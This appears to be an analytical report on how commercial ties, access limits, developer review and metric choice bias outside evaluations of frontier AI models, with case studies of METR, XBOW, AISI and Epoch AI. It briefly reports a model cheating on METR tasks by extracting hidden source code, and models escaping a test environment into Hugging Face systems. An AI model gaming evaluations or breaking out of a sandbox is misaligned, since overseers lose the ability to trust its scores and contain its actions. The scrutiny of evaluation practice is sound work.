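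In a second experiment, the benchmark was the $14 million at which eight professors of accounting and finance had valued an invented company. The researchers put 112 members of the public into groups of four, each with a buyer, a seller and an agent for each side, to negotiate the company's sale. The agents first advised their clients on its value, then gave the researchers a private estimate, with extra pay if it came close to the professors' figure. Sellers' agents put the value at $17.6 million on average and buyers' agents at $9.8 million. The buyers' agents thought their role had lowered their estimates by about $130,000, but their average was $4.2 million below the professors' figure.

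The researchers also varied how the agents were paid. Some got a fixed fee, some a share of the client's gains, and some a small base payment and the hope of more business from the client. This made no significant difference to their private estimates, though with 56 agents spread over six conditions, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect. Agents on a fixed fee favoured their client even though they had nothing to gain from it. OpenAI's stated rule of never tying outside assessors' pay to the result is sensible, but paying a fixed fee did not make the estimates impartial in this experiment.

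A third experiment paid all agents fixed fees and varied how well they knew their clients. Some never met them, while others chatted with them for a few minutes about their home towns and hobbies. The bias appeared again, with no significant difference between the groups. The agents also overestimated their own accuracy: 57% bet that their estimate was within $1.5 million of the professors' figure, but 25% were right.

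These results differ from those in Gujarat, where better incentives made auditors much more truthful. Duflo and colleagues cite earlier work by Bazerman suggesting that auditors deeply involved with a client can't be impartial, and they present their reform as a test of whether changing incentives can overcome such ties. But the reform also weakened the ties, whereas the laboratory agents were rewarded for accuracy while still working for the client. The errors probably differed too. An auditor who writes down a reading without taking it knows that it is false and can stop. The agents seem to have believed their estimates, so they saw little to correct.

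The laboratory result is probably the better guide to partner evaluations. A firm that has spent two weeks helping a developer improve a model, and plans to sell it on launch day, is in roughly the same position as an agent who has just advised a client. The comparison is loose, because an AI tester has scores, while the agents had only a packet of information about a fictional company. It fits best where a tester has to use judgement, for example in deciding whether to include a weakness in the summary.

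### Developers' scores, checked by Epoch AI

The sources consulted contain no controlled study of partner evaluations of AI models. The closest is a simulation by Bansal and Maini that used invented data companies. The other evidence compares numbers from people with a stake in the results with numbers from people who have less of a stake.

Epoch AI made the most systematic of these comparisons. It ran GPQA Diamond, a benchmark of difficult science questions, and compared its results with the scores developers had published for their own models. The comparison covers eight models, each from a different company, released between 2023 and 2025.

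| Model | Developer's score | Epoch AI's score | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.7 | 84.5 | +1.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9 | 73.2 | +1.7 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5 | 71.7 | −0.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8 | 67.0 | +2.8 |
| Grok 4 | 87.5 | 87.0 | +0.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4 | 84.8 | +1.6 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1 | 70.7 | +0.4 |
| Mistral Large | 48.6 | 51.3 | −2.7 |

Mistral hadn't published a score, so Epoch used one from an outside evaluator that Mistral had endorsed. For each model, Epoch then calculated

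z = (developer's score − Epoch's score) / standard error of Epoch's score.

By convention, a gap is statistically significant if z is above 1.96 or below −1.96. All eight z values were between −1 and 1, and Epoch concluded that systematic exaggeration is rare.

That is evidence against large exaggerations, but it provides little evidence about small ones. Epoch's standard errors ran from 2 to 3.2 points, so a developer would have had to inflate its score by about 4 to 6 points before the test flagged it. Six of the seven developer-reported scores are higher than Epoch's, and the average difference across all seven is 1.1 points. Chance could easily produce that pattern, but so could a small, steady advantage, such as prompts that suit the developer's own model.

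Epoch has its own commercial tie to OpenAI, through FrontierMath, but GPT-5's result looks much like the others. The larger problem in applying Epoch's comparison to partner evaluations is that it used GPQA, a standard benchmark with fixed answers. The developers didn't write GPQA, and they knew that outsiders would run it within days. A partner evaluator typically reports on its own tasks under its own scoring rule. Epoch's comparison can show that companies mostly report their scores correctly, but it can't show whether an evaluator's own tasks and scoring rule are fair.

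### Two evaluators and the same two models

For Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, readers can compare a partner evaluation with tests by an organisation that has no product to sell. XBOW, which has ties to both Anthropic and OpenAI, ranked the two models on its own benchmark. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) also tested them. AISI is a government body with no commercial stake in the scores, but it depends on developers for early access. In May 2026 it announced a partnership with Microsoft, which develops its own models.

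AISI uses two kinds of cybersecurity test. One is a set of separate tasks at several levels of difficulty, each testing a particular skill. The other is a "cyber range", a simulated computer network in which the model has to complete a long chain of steps. One range, "The Last Ones", has 32 steps, and AISI estimates it would take a human expert about 20 hours.

Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the cyber range. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that it finished in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model. GPT-5.5 then finished the range in 2 of 10 attempts. On the separate expert-level tasks, GPT-5.5 scored 71.4% and Mythos Preview scored 68.6%, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* (2026). That gap is within the margin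 of error. It is also smaller than the gap between two AISI figures for Mythos Preview on expert tasks, 68.6% and the 73% it first reported.

Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* took these results as a sign that the promised head start for defenders was disappearing. AISI then tested a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview, and the gap widened. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) reports that the new checkpoint completed the range in 6 of 10 attempts, compared with 3 of 10 for GPT-5.5. The new checkpoint also completed a second range, "Cooling Tower", which no model had finished before.

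| Test | Mythos Preview | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, expert tasks | 68.6% | 71.4% |
| AISI, 32-step range, first results | 3 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| AISI, 32-step range, May 2026 | 6 of 10 (newer checkpoint) | 3 of 10 |
| AISI, "Cooling Tower", May 2026 | 3 of 10 (newer checkpoint) | 0 of 10 |
| XBOW, web benchmark | First | Second |

With only ten attempts, the first results, 3 and 2, give no basis for ranking the models. Even 6 against 3 is weak evidence by itself, because two models with the same chance of success on each attempt would differ by three or more about a quarter of the time. The "Cooling Tower" result adds some support because it points in the same direction.

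XBOW and AISI agree that Mythos Preview is well ahead of Opus 4.6. Based on the newer checkpoint's results, they also agree that it is ahead of GPT-5.5, although the size of that lead in XBOW's tests depends on the measure. In those tests, Mythos Preview isn't the best choice once cost is counted. That finding has some outside support, although XBOW chose which analysis to cite. Ziegler says Point Estimate's analysis of AISI's data reached a similar view, that letting GPT-5.5 run for longer is often the better option.

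The change of checkpoint may also explain why XBOW rated the two models as similar in April but put Mythos Preview clearly ahead in May. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) found that many early comparisons had used an internal checkpoint that was very close to GPT-5.5, while the version Anthropic gave its partners on April 7 was much stronger. Both of XBOW's statements could then have been accurate for the version tested at the time. Ziegler doesn't say which checkpoint XBOW tested, so this remains a guess.

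Epoch combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks into one index. It estimated that the April version was about 7 months ahead of the earlier trend (uncertainty range 3 to 13 months) and GPT-5.5 about 3 months ahead (1 to 5 months), so the ranges overlap. The index isn't a fully separate check on XBOW because it includes XBOW's benchmark. Epoch included that benchmark even though it couldn't confirm any details with XBOW beyond what the company had published.

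XBOW and AISI agree on the ranking of the models, the question in which XBOW had the least at stake. XBOW had more to gain from its conclusion that a model needs the right harness, which AISI did not set out to test. AISI does say that its own simple harness understates what models could do with a stronger one, which supports the general point, but it gives no reason to think that the stronger harness has to be commercial, let alone XBOW's.

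Other security companies reached conclusions similar to XBOW's. Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026) reports that vendors consistently found the models worked best alongside experienced security researchers. They may well be right, but companies that sell security expertise all benefit from that finding, so their agreement is weaker evidence than the same number of independent confirmations would be.

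The accounts Epoch AI collected from users of Mythos Preview differ more sharply. Palo Alto Networks, a security company in Anthropic's Project Glasswing, wrote that frontier models had done the equivalent of a year's penetration testing in under three weeks. The lead maintainer of curl, a widely used open-source program for transferring data, saw no evidence that the model was better than earlier tools. It had found one minor flaw in curl and raised four false alarms. Palo Alto Networks' commercial interests could explain the difference, but so could the choice of code. Curl is one of the most heavily checked programs in the world, and other AI tools had already been through it, so there may have been little left to find. To separate the two explanations, testers with and without a commercial tie would have to run the same model on the same code.

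## Who controls access and publication

Before a model's release, only its developer can arrange an outside evaluation. The developer decides who tests the model, which version they get, how long they have it, and how much inside information they receive. It often also has a say in what the testers may publish, and it can have all of this control even if it doesn't pay them.

Most of the documented terms come from safety evaluators, who publish more about their contracts than customers such as Harvey do, but even they disclose little. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) write in *Frontier AI Auditing* that developers usually grant access to non-public information through one-off contracts whose terms the public rarely sees. Some of the paper's authors work at METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which all test unreleased models, so they know these contracts at first hand, but their employers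 would gain from the deeper access the paper recommends.

### Choosing the evaluator

Honest evaluators can reach different results on the same model because they use different tasks, harnesses and standards of proof. A developer that knows how they work can influence the published result by choosing among them. Suppose five firms would honestly give a model scores that vary around 80 with a standard deviation of 3 points. If the developer always picks the firm that would give the highest score, the published score will average about 83.5. Developers can't predict scores that well, but past reports give them some idea of which firms are strict.

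Developers have good reasons to be selective, since a careless tester could leak an unreleased model and an inexperienced one could misinterpret its behaviour. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) asks for evaluators who know how such tests go wrong and are independent, which rules out owning shares in the developer or depending on it financially. OpenAI sometimes approves people individually. Transluce, a non-profit research lab, agreed in November 2026 to examine OpenAI's internal tests for behaviour such as deception. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, OpenAI must approve each participating staff member and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest.

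These reasons justify turning away an unsafe or unqualified tester, but they don't justify letting the developer choose among those who qualify. Someone else could make that choice, or it could be made by lottery, as in Gujarat.

A developer also interprets its own criteria for choosing evaluators. One evaluator Anthropic chose is the consulting firm Accenture, which already has the largest deployment of Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code. *OpenAI will let outside groups test its models during training* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic is paying Accenture at least $1 billion over five years. Accenture may be big enough not to depend on that money, and when Anthropic announced the arrangement, it said the funds should come from a common pool or from government, but neither source of funding exists yet. Still, an outside body applying the same criteria might well have chosen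 a firm with fewer ties to Anthropic.

The developer loses much of its control over access and publication once the model is public. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists fifteen reports on models and labels twelve of them as partnerships with a developer. METR produced the other three, all on the Chinese models DeepSeek and Qwen, without any company's involvement.

### Time and depth of access

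System cards and evaluators' reports sometimes state how long an outside test lasted. The periods in the table below come from miclchen's list. Many developers disclose nothing, so these periods may not be typical.

| Model | Release | Evaluator | Documented period |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| o3 and o4-mini | April 2025 | METR | 15 days (OpenAI) or three weeks (METR) |
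| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR | Three weeks |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | METR | Two weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | UK AI Security Institute | 3 working days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | One week |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |

Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations of serious risks. None of the tests in the table lasted that long. METR got access to GPT-5 four weeks (20 business days) before its release, but had to share preliminary results after three weeks.

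A short test can make a model look safer even if the tester reports everything. If a model misbehaves in a share *p* of runs, the chance of seeing this at least once in *n* runs is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

If a behaviour occurs once in a thousand runs, a tester with time for 500 runs has a 39% chance of seeing it, and one with time for 2,000 has an 86% chance. Either could miss it and truthfully report not having observed it. Limited time has a similar effect on tests of ability, because testers may not find the prompts and tools that bring out a model's best work. The model then looks both less dangerous and less useful than it is, so a developer has no reason to rush a customer whose score it hopes to quote.

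Apollo Research, which tests whether models scheme against their developers, gave no formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 because it had too little time with the model. Anthropic supplied one checkpoint on January 24, 2026 and another on January 26, ten days before the launch, and Apollo thought the experiments it needed would take too long to develop. Anthropic's system card discloses this, but a reader who counts outside warnings could easily mistake the lack of one from Apollo for good news.

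What evaluators can access matters as much as how long they have. When Apollo tested OpenAI's o1 in 2024, it couldn't read the model's reasoning and had to ask the model for summaries. OpenAI's system card for o1 warns that the summaries may not have been faithful. METR got much more access to GPT-5.6 Sol in 2026, including the raw reasoning and a version without some of the usual restrictions.

METR (2026) tried to estimate the length of task, in hours of human work, that GPT-5.6 Sol completes half the time. It couldn't get a reliable measurement because the model often cheated, for example by extracting hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. The estimate was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 if it counted as success, and METR considered neither figure robust. It nevertheless concluded that the model was not far ahead of others in software and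 research, based partly on the long-term trend and partly on benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. Nothing suggests that those scores were wrong, but METR was relying on evidence from the developer because its own measurement had failed.

For GPT-5, OpenAI answered what METR called an "assurance checklist", and METR wrote in its *Progress Report* (2025) that the answers made it more confident that its measurements weren't misleading. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR wrote that many of its checks relied on specific assurances from OpenAI. An outside tester can't confirm such answers without access to the company's records and staff.

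Developers have stronger reasons to limit the depth of evaluators' access than to limit its length. Anthropic says that some of its safety information could help malicious actors, and that details of its training and computing power are commercially sensitive. These are good reasons to let only a few people see the material, on the developer's premises if necessary, but they have little bearing on whether those people get three days or twenty. A longer test costs the developer money if it delays a launch, but OpenAI allowed four weeks of testing for GPT-5.

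### Which checkpoint the evaluator gets

An accurate score for one checkpoint can mislead readers about another. METR spent its seven days with GPT-4.5 testing an earlier checkpoint than the one OpenAI released. The UK institute tested an early snapshot of Claude Sonnet 4.5. Epoch AI examined the early results for Claude Mythos Preview and found that the difference between checkpoints was large enough to change comparisons with GPT-5.5.

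Testing an early version of a model can give a misleading picture of the released one. If later training makes the model more capable, the test understates what it can do. If the developer adds safeguards after the test, the tester may report dangers that users won't meet. A developer with several checkpoints could also hand over the one it expects to do best, and the tester might never know that there were others.

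Developers often have an innocent reason for giving evaluators an early version of a model. They keep changing the model until shortly before launch, so evaluators who wait for the final version have less time to test it. This justifies early access, but readers still need to know which version was tested. A developer can give a checkpoint an identifying label without revealing how it trained the model, and evaluators can repeat a few tests on the released model to see whether the results still hold.

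For some risks, evaluators need to test a model before its final version. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) cites an incident in which OpenAI's models broke out of their test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The problem arose much earlier in development, so testing the final version could not have caught it. Apollo had an interest in this conclusion because it was trying to become an embedded evaluator, one that works inside the developer's company, but the point about timing holds regardless of that interest.

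On September 22, 2026, OpenAI said it would let outside groups assess models during training. Constantin reported that it named no partners and set no terms, although ten days earlier its chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised evaluators the right to publish. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named as partners Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models. Transluce will get access to at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but its agreement bars it from publishing results about such models, so its public report will cover only models OpenAI has already released.

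### Review, delay and veto

A developer might read a draft to correct a mistake, remove a secret, gain time to fix a security flaw or block an unwelcome conclusion. The evaluator can still publish its judgement in the first three cases, but in the last, readers learn only the conclusions the developer accepts.

Under the contract excerpts that OpenAI published in 2025, assessors may publish their work for research purposes only if the use is non-commercial, discloses no confidential information and has OpenAI's written approval. OpenAI says it supports publication after a review for "confidentiality and factual accuracy", but the excerpts don't limit the grounds on which it may refuse.

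The definition of confidential information widens this power further. It includes all output from a non-public model and any work an assessor creates by using one. A model counts as non-public until OpenAI releases it to the general public, and the definition applies to each version separately. A flaw found only in a checkpoint that is never released could therefore stay secret after the launch, although one of the excerpts lifts most confidentiality duties after two years. Even a review limited to confidential information could cover almost everything an evaluator found before release.

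METR noted in August 2025 that its GPT-5 report had needed approval from OpenAI's communications and legal staff, unlike any other report then on its website. Longterm Wiki's *Details about METR’s evaluation of OpenAI GPT-5* preserves the note. METR attached similar notes to its reports on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025 and GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026.

In the June report, METR says it had an informal understanding with OpenAI that the company would check for confidential material but would not approve or reject conclusions about risk. METR says the review did not lead it to change any conclusions or its tone. But it says OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions that depended on non-public information, and that the public therefore shouldn't rely on the evaluation as formal oversight.

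METR's account is good evidence that OpenAI didn't rewrite these reports. It can't show whether OpenAI has ever blocked another evaluator's report, because readers see only the reports OpenAI approved. There's no sign that OpenAI has done this, but an evaluator whose report was blocked might be unable to explain why, since the contract's terms count as confidential.

Removing secrets can also weaken a report without changing its conclusions. Sato, who works at METR, listed what it had cut from the GPT-5 report: longer extracts from the model's reasoning, some context about an interim report, and details and exact wording from the assurance checklist. He said the cuts didn't affect METR's conclusions. But METR's confidence was based partly on the checklist, which readers couldn't examine in full.

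OpenAI's newer agreements come closer to a right of comment. Apollo's terms, quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), let OpenAI request the removal of confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but "not simply because a finding is unfavorable". Apollo may tell readers how the removals affect its conclusions. It can publish what employees tell it only if it can establish the point independently or OpenAI formally confirms it, but it can report that OpenAI declined to confirm something. Transluce has editorial control of its report and will also say which requests for access OpenAI refused, which gives OpenAI a reason not to refuse.

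Anthropic has no veto over the publication of METR's risk analysis, according to *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026), a Japanese news report on their agreement. METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic suggests that this arrangement lets the public read METR's criticism but see little of the evidence behind it. In August, Anthropic had said in the public version of a document that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version called exceeding that factor plausible. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

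A developer can also affect what readers believe by delaying a report, even if it doesn't change the text. XBOW's findings on Mythos Preview came out five weeks after Anthropic's system card. Until then, readers didn't have XBOW's criticism of the model's cost or its weak result on a safety test. XBOW had asked models to judge whether scripts were safe to run on a customer's website, and Ziegler reports that Mythos Preview was right 77.8% of the time, compared with 81.2% for the older Opus 4.6. He doesn't say who set the publication date. XBOW may have needed some of the time itself, and it used the interval to add GPT-5.5 to its comparison.

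A company can review a draft for any of the usual reasons without having a veto over it. The evaluator can consider factual corrections and decide whether to accept them, and it can remove secrets and mark where it did so. Security flaws justify a delay, since publishing one before it is repaired would help attackers, but the delay can have a fixed end. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reports that OpenAI's September 2026 principles ask for time to fix problems before the findings are published and for the right to request cuts. Brundage and colleagues would likewise give companies a structured chance to correct errors, without influence over the conclusions.

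Deciding whether to publish a conclusion is difficult when the conclusion is itself a secret. How fast Anthropic's research is accelerating, for example, matters to the public but would also interest a competitor. The company with the most to lose is badly placed to make that decision. If Transluce disputes cuts to its report, it can take the dispute to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will also receive the full report. This moves the decision away from the staff whose work is under review but keeps it within OpenAI's own structure.

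### The next invitation

An evaluator's wish to be invited back most affects choices that no reader would call dishonest, such as whether to include a weakness in the summary or how long to look for another. If the developer invites strict evaluators back slightly less often, published reports will also become milder over the years, even if no evaluator changes its standards.

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because Anthropic can take back any authority METR has over it. Gyges also cites METR's own disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works in a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. By comparison, an accountant with a close personal relationship to a client would normally have to step aside.

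METR's work with Anthropic is the best evidence that evaluators can criticise a developer without losing access. In March 2026, METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from misbehaviour by Opus 4.6 was very low, but criticised the company's reasoning and suspected that its tests had missed some bad behaviour (METR, 2026). METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* is blunter, and concludes that Anthropic hadn't adequately supported its claim of very low risk. In October, Anthropic announced that it was giving a METR team nearly the same access as an employee.

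So evaluators don't always lose access when they criticize a developer. But METR is so well known that dropping it after a harsh report would attract attention. A developer could stop inviting a small firm without anyone noticing, and the firm might not be able to tell whether its last report was the reason.

Customers have more to lose in the short term than METR, which can still test a model after its release, though with less inside information. If Anthropic left Harvey out of the next round of early access, a competitor could offer the new model to law firms first.

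## Choosing the metric after seeing the results

Testing a model usually produces several measurements, such as the share of tasks completed, the steps and tokens used, the time taken and the cost. Post hoc metric choice means deciding which of these to report, or to put in the headline, after seeing the results. An evaluator that hopes to be invited back can use it to please the developer without falsifying anything.

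This inflates findings even when every published number is true. Suppose a new model is exactly as good as an old one, so that on any single measurement luck puts the new model ahead half the time. If an evaluator has *k* measurements with independent errors and reports the most favourable, the chance that it can report a lead is

1 − (1/2)^*k*.

With four measurements, that is 94%. Measurements from the same runs tend to be correlated, which lowers the figure, but it stays above the 50% for an evaluator who committed to one measurement.

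The evaluator doesn't have to calculate all four for this to happen. If it would have headlined the token count instead after a disappointing step count, a good step count is weaker evidence than it looks, because readers would never have seen a bad one in the headline. Statisticians call this the "garden of forking paths". According to *Trusting the Tool* (2026), a study of how language models check code for security flaws, research on language models is especially prone to this problem because researchers can vary the prompts without limit.

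Even without luck, the same system can get very different scores depending on how it is measured. The security vendor 0sec (2026) ran its agent on a public set of 104 hacking challenges, 39 of which no longer worked. The agent solved 45, which is 43.3% of the whole set or 69.2% of the challenges that still worked. On a repaired copy of the set, counting the best of several attempts, it solved 87.5%. The agent, the model and the limit on turns were the same each time. All three scores are correct, so a vendor could truthfully advertise any of them.

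### Opus 4.7 under two budgets

XBOW, the security-testing firm with ties to both Anthropic and OpenAI, reported on three new models in less than four weeks in April and May 2026. It used the same internal benchmarking system for all three, built from open-source applications in which XBOW had found real vulnerabilities. The system keeps each application at its vulnerable version. XBOW's agents attack the applications, and XBOW counts how many of the known vulnerabilities they find.

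The report on Claude Opus 4.7 came out on April 16, the day Anthropic released the model. *Smaller Bites, Bigger Meals* (Ziegler, 2026) says the new model at first "looked weak". XBOW had given every model a fixed number of completions, which are responses in which the model writes the next commands to run. Under that limit, Opus 4.7 found noticeably fewer vulnerabilities than earlier models.

Ziegler then saw that Opus 4.6 wrote long scripts that tried several things at once, while Opus 4.7 took small, targeted steps. Even at its highest effort setting, Opus 4.7 took much smaller steps than other models. XBOW therefore compared the models by total tokens used, "and the picture flipped". Opus 4.7 needed more completions to find a vulnerability but fewer tokens.

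Suppose, for example, that one model needs 20 steps of 3,000 tokens each to find a flaw (60,000 tokens in total), and another needs 50 steps of 1,000 tokens each (50,000 in total). Only the first model succeeds with a limit of 30 steps, and only the second succeeds with a limit of 55,000 tokens.

XBOW had a good reason to switch, because its customers want to know what a test costs and how long it takes. They don't need to know how many pieces the model divides the work into. Any limit is also somewhat arbitrary. AISI points out that a fixed token budget runs out on the longest tasks first, so a failure may mean only that the model needed a larger budget. No tested model could finish AISI's 32-step simulated network attack with fewer than 30 million tokens. The Decoder reports that about 8% of the cybersecurity tasks in an AISI study were solved only with a budget above 10 million tokens.

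An evaluator who counts tokens still has to decide how to weight input and output. A model processes its earlier work again at each step, so taking many small steps adds input tokens, which developers usually charge less for than output tokens. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), counts each output token in full and each new input token at 23%, then adds 2% for every input token, new or repeated. XBOW's April report used total tokens. If that total included input tokens, it put a model that takes many steps at a disadvantage, so XBOW hadn't picked the version most favorable to Opus 4.7.

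XBOW also compared the models by time, with a similar result. Because it had tested a pre-production version of Opus 4.7, it couldn't fairly compare how quickly the models responded, so it measured only the time their commands took to run. Ziegler disclosed this and expected Opus 4.7 to spend less time responding too, because it writes fewer tokens.

The more serious problem is that XBOW had counted steps before, when doing so helped a new model. In August 2025, de Moor and Ziegler reported in *XBOW Unleashes GPT-5’s Hidden Hacking Power, Doubling Performance* that an agent using GPT-5 needed a median of 17 iterations to craft an exploit, compared with 24 for XBOW's previous mix of Claude Sonnet and Gemini. They took this as a sign of efficiency, but they also wrote that GPT-5 packs unusually long sequences of commands into a single iteration. Some of the drop could therefore have come from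 larger steps, and they gave no token count that would separate this effect from greater efficiency.

So XBOW corrected for step size when it lowered a new model's score but not when it raised one. This may not have been deliberate. A new version that does worse than its predecessor is surprising, and people check surprising results. But checking only the disappointing results biases the published scores upward. Suppose a metric is equally likely to rate a new model 5 points too high or 5 points too low. An evaluator that finds and corrects only the low scores will publish scores that are 2.5 points too high on average.

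### Miss rates for GPT-5.5

A week after the Opus 4.7 report, XBOW led its report on GPT-5.5 with a different measurement, the miss rate, which it named as the primary metric. XBOW reported that GPT-5 missed 40% of the known vulnerabilities, Opus 4.6 missed 18% and GPT-5.5 missed 10%.

A miss rate suits this kind of work because a customer remains exposed to every flaw a test misses. It also makes progress look larger than a pass rate does once scores are high. Going from an 18% to a 10% miss rate cuts the misses by 44%. The same change raises the pass rate from 82% to 90%, which is 8 points, or about 10% more vulnerabilities found.

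In August 2025, when scores were lower, XBOW reported pass rates on its internal benchmarks, which GPT-5 raised from 55% to 79%. That was a 44% increase in vulnerabilities found and a 53% cut in those missed, so the choice between pass rates and miss rates mattered less. There is no evidence that XBOW switched to miss rates to make the results look more impressive, and readers could convert one into the other because XBOW published the actual rates.

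Results from different XBOW reports also may not be comparable. The 79% pass rate from August is a 21% miss rate, but in April 2026 XBOW put GPT-5's miss rate at 40%. XBOW may have added harder applications, changed its agent or set a different budget, but it didn't explain the difference in the April report.

The written results didn't include the new token measure from the week before. XBOW instead compared successive GPT models by how many actions they took before finding a vulnerability, though it had just found that kind of count misleading for Opus 4.7. This may have been reasonable if OpenAI's models all take actions of similar size, but XBOW didn't say whether they do. None of the three miss rates was for Opus 4.7. That model appeared only in a comparison of visual acuity, which tests whether a model can click the right small button on a web page. GPT-5.5 scored 97.5% on that test,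 while Opus 4.7 had scored 98.5% and Opus 4.6 only 54.5%.

### Relative cuts for Mythos Preview

In its May 12 report on Claude Mythos Preview, XBOW stopped giving miss rates in the main text and gave relative reductions instead. Ziegler wrote that the model missed 42% fewer vulnerabilities than Opus 4.6. When both models could also read the application's source code, it missed 55% fewer. A model passed a case only if it found a working exploit within 80 actions.

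A relative cut can't tell readers how many vulnerabilities a model misses unless they know where it started. The GPT-5.5 report supplies a possible starting point, an 18% miss rate for Opus 4.6. A 42% cut from there gives

18% × (1 − 0.42) = 10.4%.

That is almost the same as GPT-5.5's 10%. In June, when XBOW added GPT-5.5 to its product, *GPT-5.5 and XBOW* (Ford, 2026) also expressed OpenAI's result as a relative cut, with 75% fewer misses than GPT-5 and 44% fewer than Opus 4.6. Side by side, the figures no longer show a lead for Mythos Preview.

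| | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview (implied) | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miss rate | 18% | 10.4% | 10% |
| Pass rate | 82% | 89.6% | 90% |
| Gain over Opus 4.6 | – | 7.6 points | 8 points |
| Cut in misses | – | 42% | 44% |
| Odds of success | 4.6 | 8.6 | 9.0 |

The middle column doesn't establish which model has the lower implied miss rate, because XBOW rounded its figures. Mythos Preview's rate could be anywhere from 10.1% to 10.8%, and GPT-5.5's from 9.5% to 10.5%. Ford's 44% doesn't settle the order either, since it is exactly what April's rounded figures give and probably restates them.

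The 18% also may not belong in the calculation. XBOW's April report didn't state the limit on actions behind its miss rates. Its headline figures may have combined tests with and without source code, because the report gave them before discussing the two kinds of test separately. The 42% apparently covers only tests without source code. If Opus 4.6 had missed 25% of vulnerabilities under the May conditions, Mythos Preview would have missed 14.5%. If Opus 4.6 had missed 14%, Mythos Preview would have missed about 8%. The arithmetic therefore can't prove a tie, but it shows that XBOW's published reductions give no grounds for ranking Mythos Preview above GPT-5.5.

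The 55% cut is even harder to interpret, because it could mean fewer additional vulnerabilities found than the 42% cut. Source code makes vulnerabilities easier to find, so Opus 4.6 probably missed fewer to begin with when it had the code. If it missed 18% without the code, the 42% cut is 7.6 percentage points. The 55% cut would be smaller than that if Opus 4.6 missed under 14% with the code.

Ziegler left Opus 4.7 off the chart for this benchmark because, he wrote, the model interacts with XBOW's system in a way that makes this measurement less relevant. He referred readers to the April report. But Opus 4.7 was Anthropic's newest generally available model, and a customer deciding whether to wait for Mythos Preview would have wanted that comparison most. XBOW had already found a measurement that suited Opus 4.7, yet Ziegler's text includes no token results for the model.

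### From pass rates to odds

Ziegler first compared Mythos Preview, Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 by pass rate for a given number of actions. Mythos Preview needed far fewer actions than Opus 4.6, but its advantage over GPT-5.5 was "less pronounced". He wrote that the result becomes clearer after two adjustments. He replaced the budget of actions with a budget of output tokens, and he replaced the pass rate with the odds of success:

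odds = pass rate / miss rate.

On this view, he concluded, Mythos Preview finds vulnerabilities with "absolutely unprecedented precision", token for token.

Converting scores to odds magnifies differences between high scores. On the implied figures, Opus 4.6 has odds of 82/18, or 4.6, and Mythos Preview has odds of 89.6/10.4, or 8.6, so a gain of 7.6 points nearly doubles the odds. The same gain would raise the odds only from 1.0 to 1.4 for a model starting at 50%, but from 11.5 to 249 for one starting at 92%. On a benchmark of 100 tasks, a model that solved 99 would have about twice the odds of one that solved 98, and one lucky task could account for the difference.

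There is a serious case for using odds. A model that goes from 98% to 99% has halved its failures, and the last few tasks are often the hardest. CAISI uses an odds scale for similar comparisons. It assumes that the chance of solving a task depends on the difference between the model's ability and the task's difficulty. On its scale, 400 points means ten times the odds, so an increase in odds from 4.6 to 8.6 would add about 110 points.

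CAISI also gives the ordinary scores, with their standard errors and budgets, so a reader who distrusts the odds scale can compare the models without it. On ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn a known flaw in Chrome's V8 engine into a working attack, Mythos Preview scored 57.2 ± 1.1 and GPT-5.5 scored 40.7 ± 1.1. GPT-5.5 scored higher on a set of hacking puzzles, 70.5 ± 2.7 against 65.6 ± 2.8, but that gap is small enough to be chance.

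XBOW's two adjustments have different effects, which is a reason to show them separately. Converting pass rates to odds at a fixed budget stretches the gaps between models but keeps their order, because a higher pass rate always means higher odds. Changing the budget can change the order, as it did for Opus 4.7. When an evaluator makes both changes at once, readers can't tell how much of a striking result comes from the model using fewer tokens and how much from the stretched scale.

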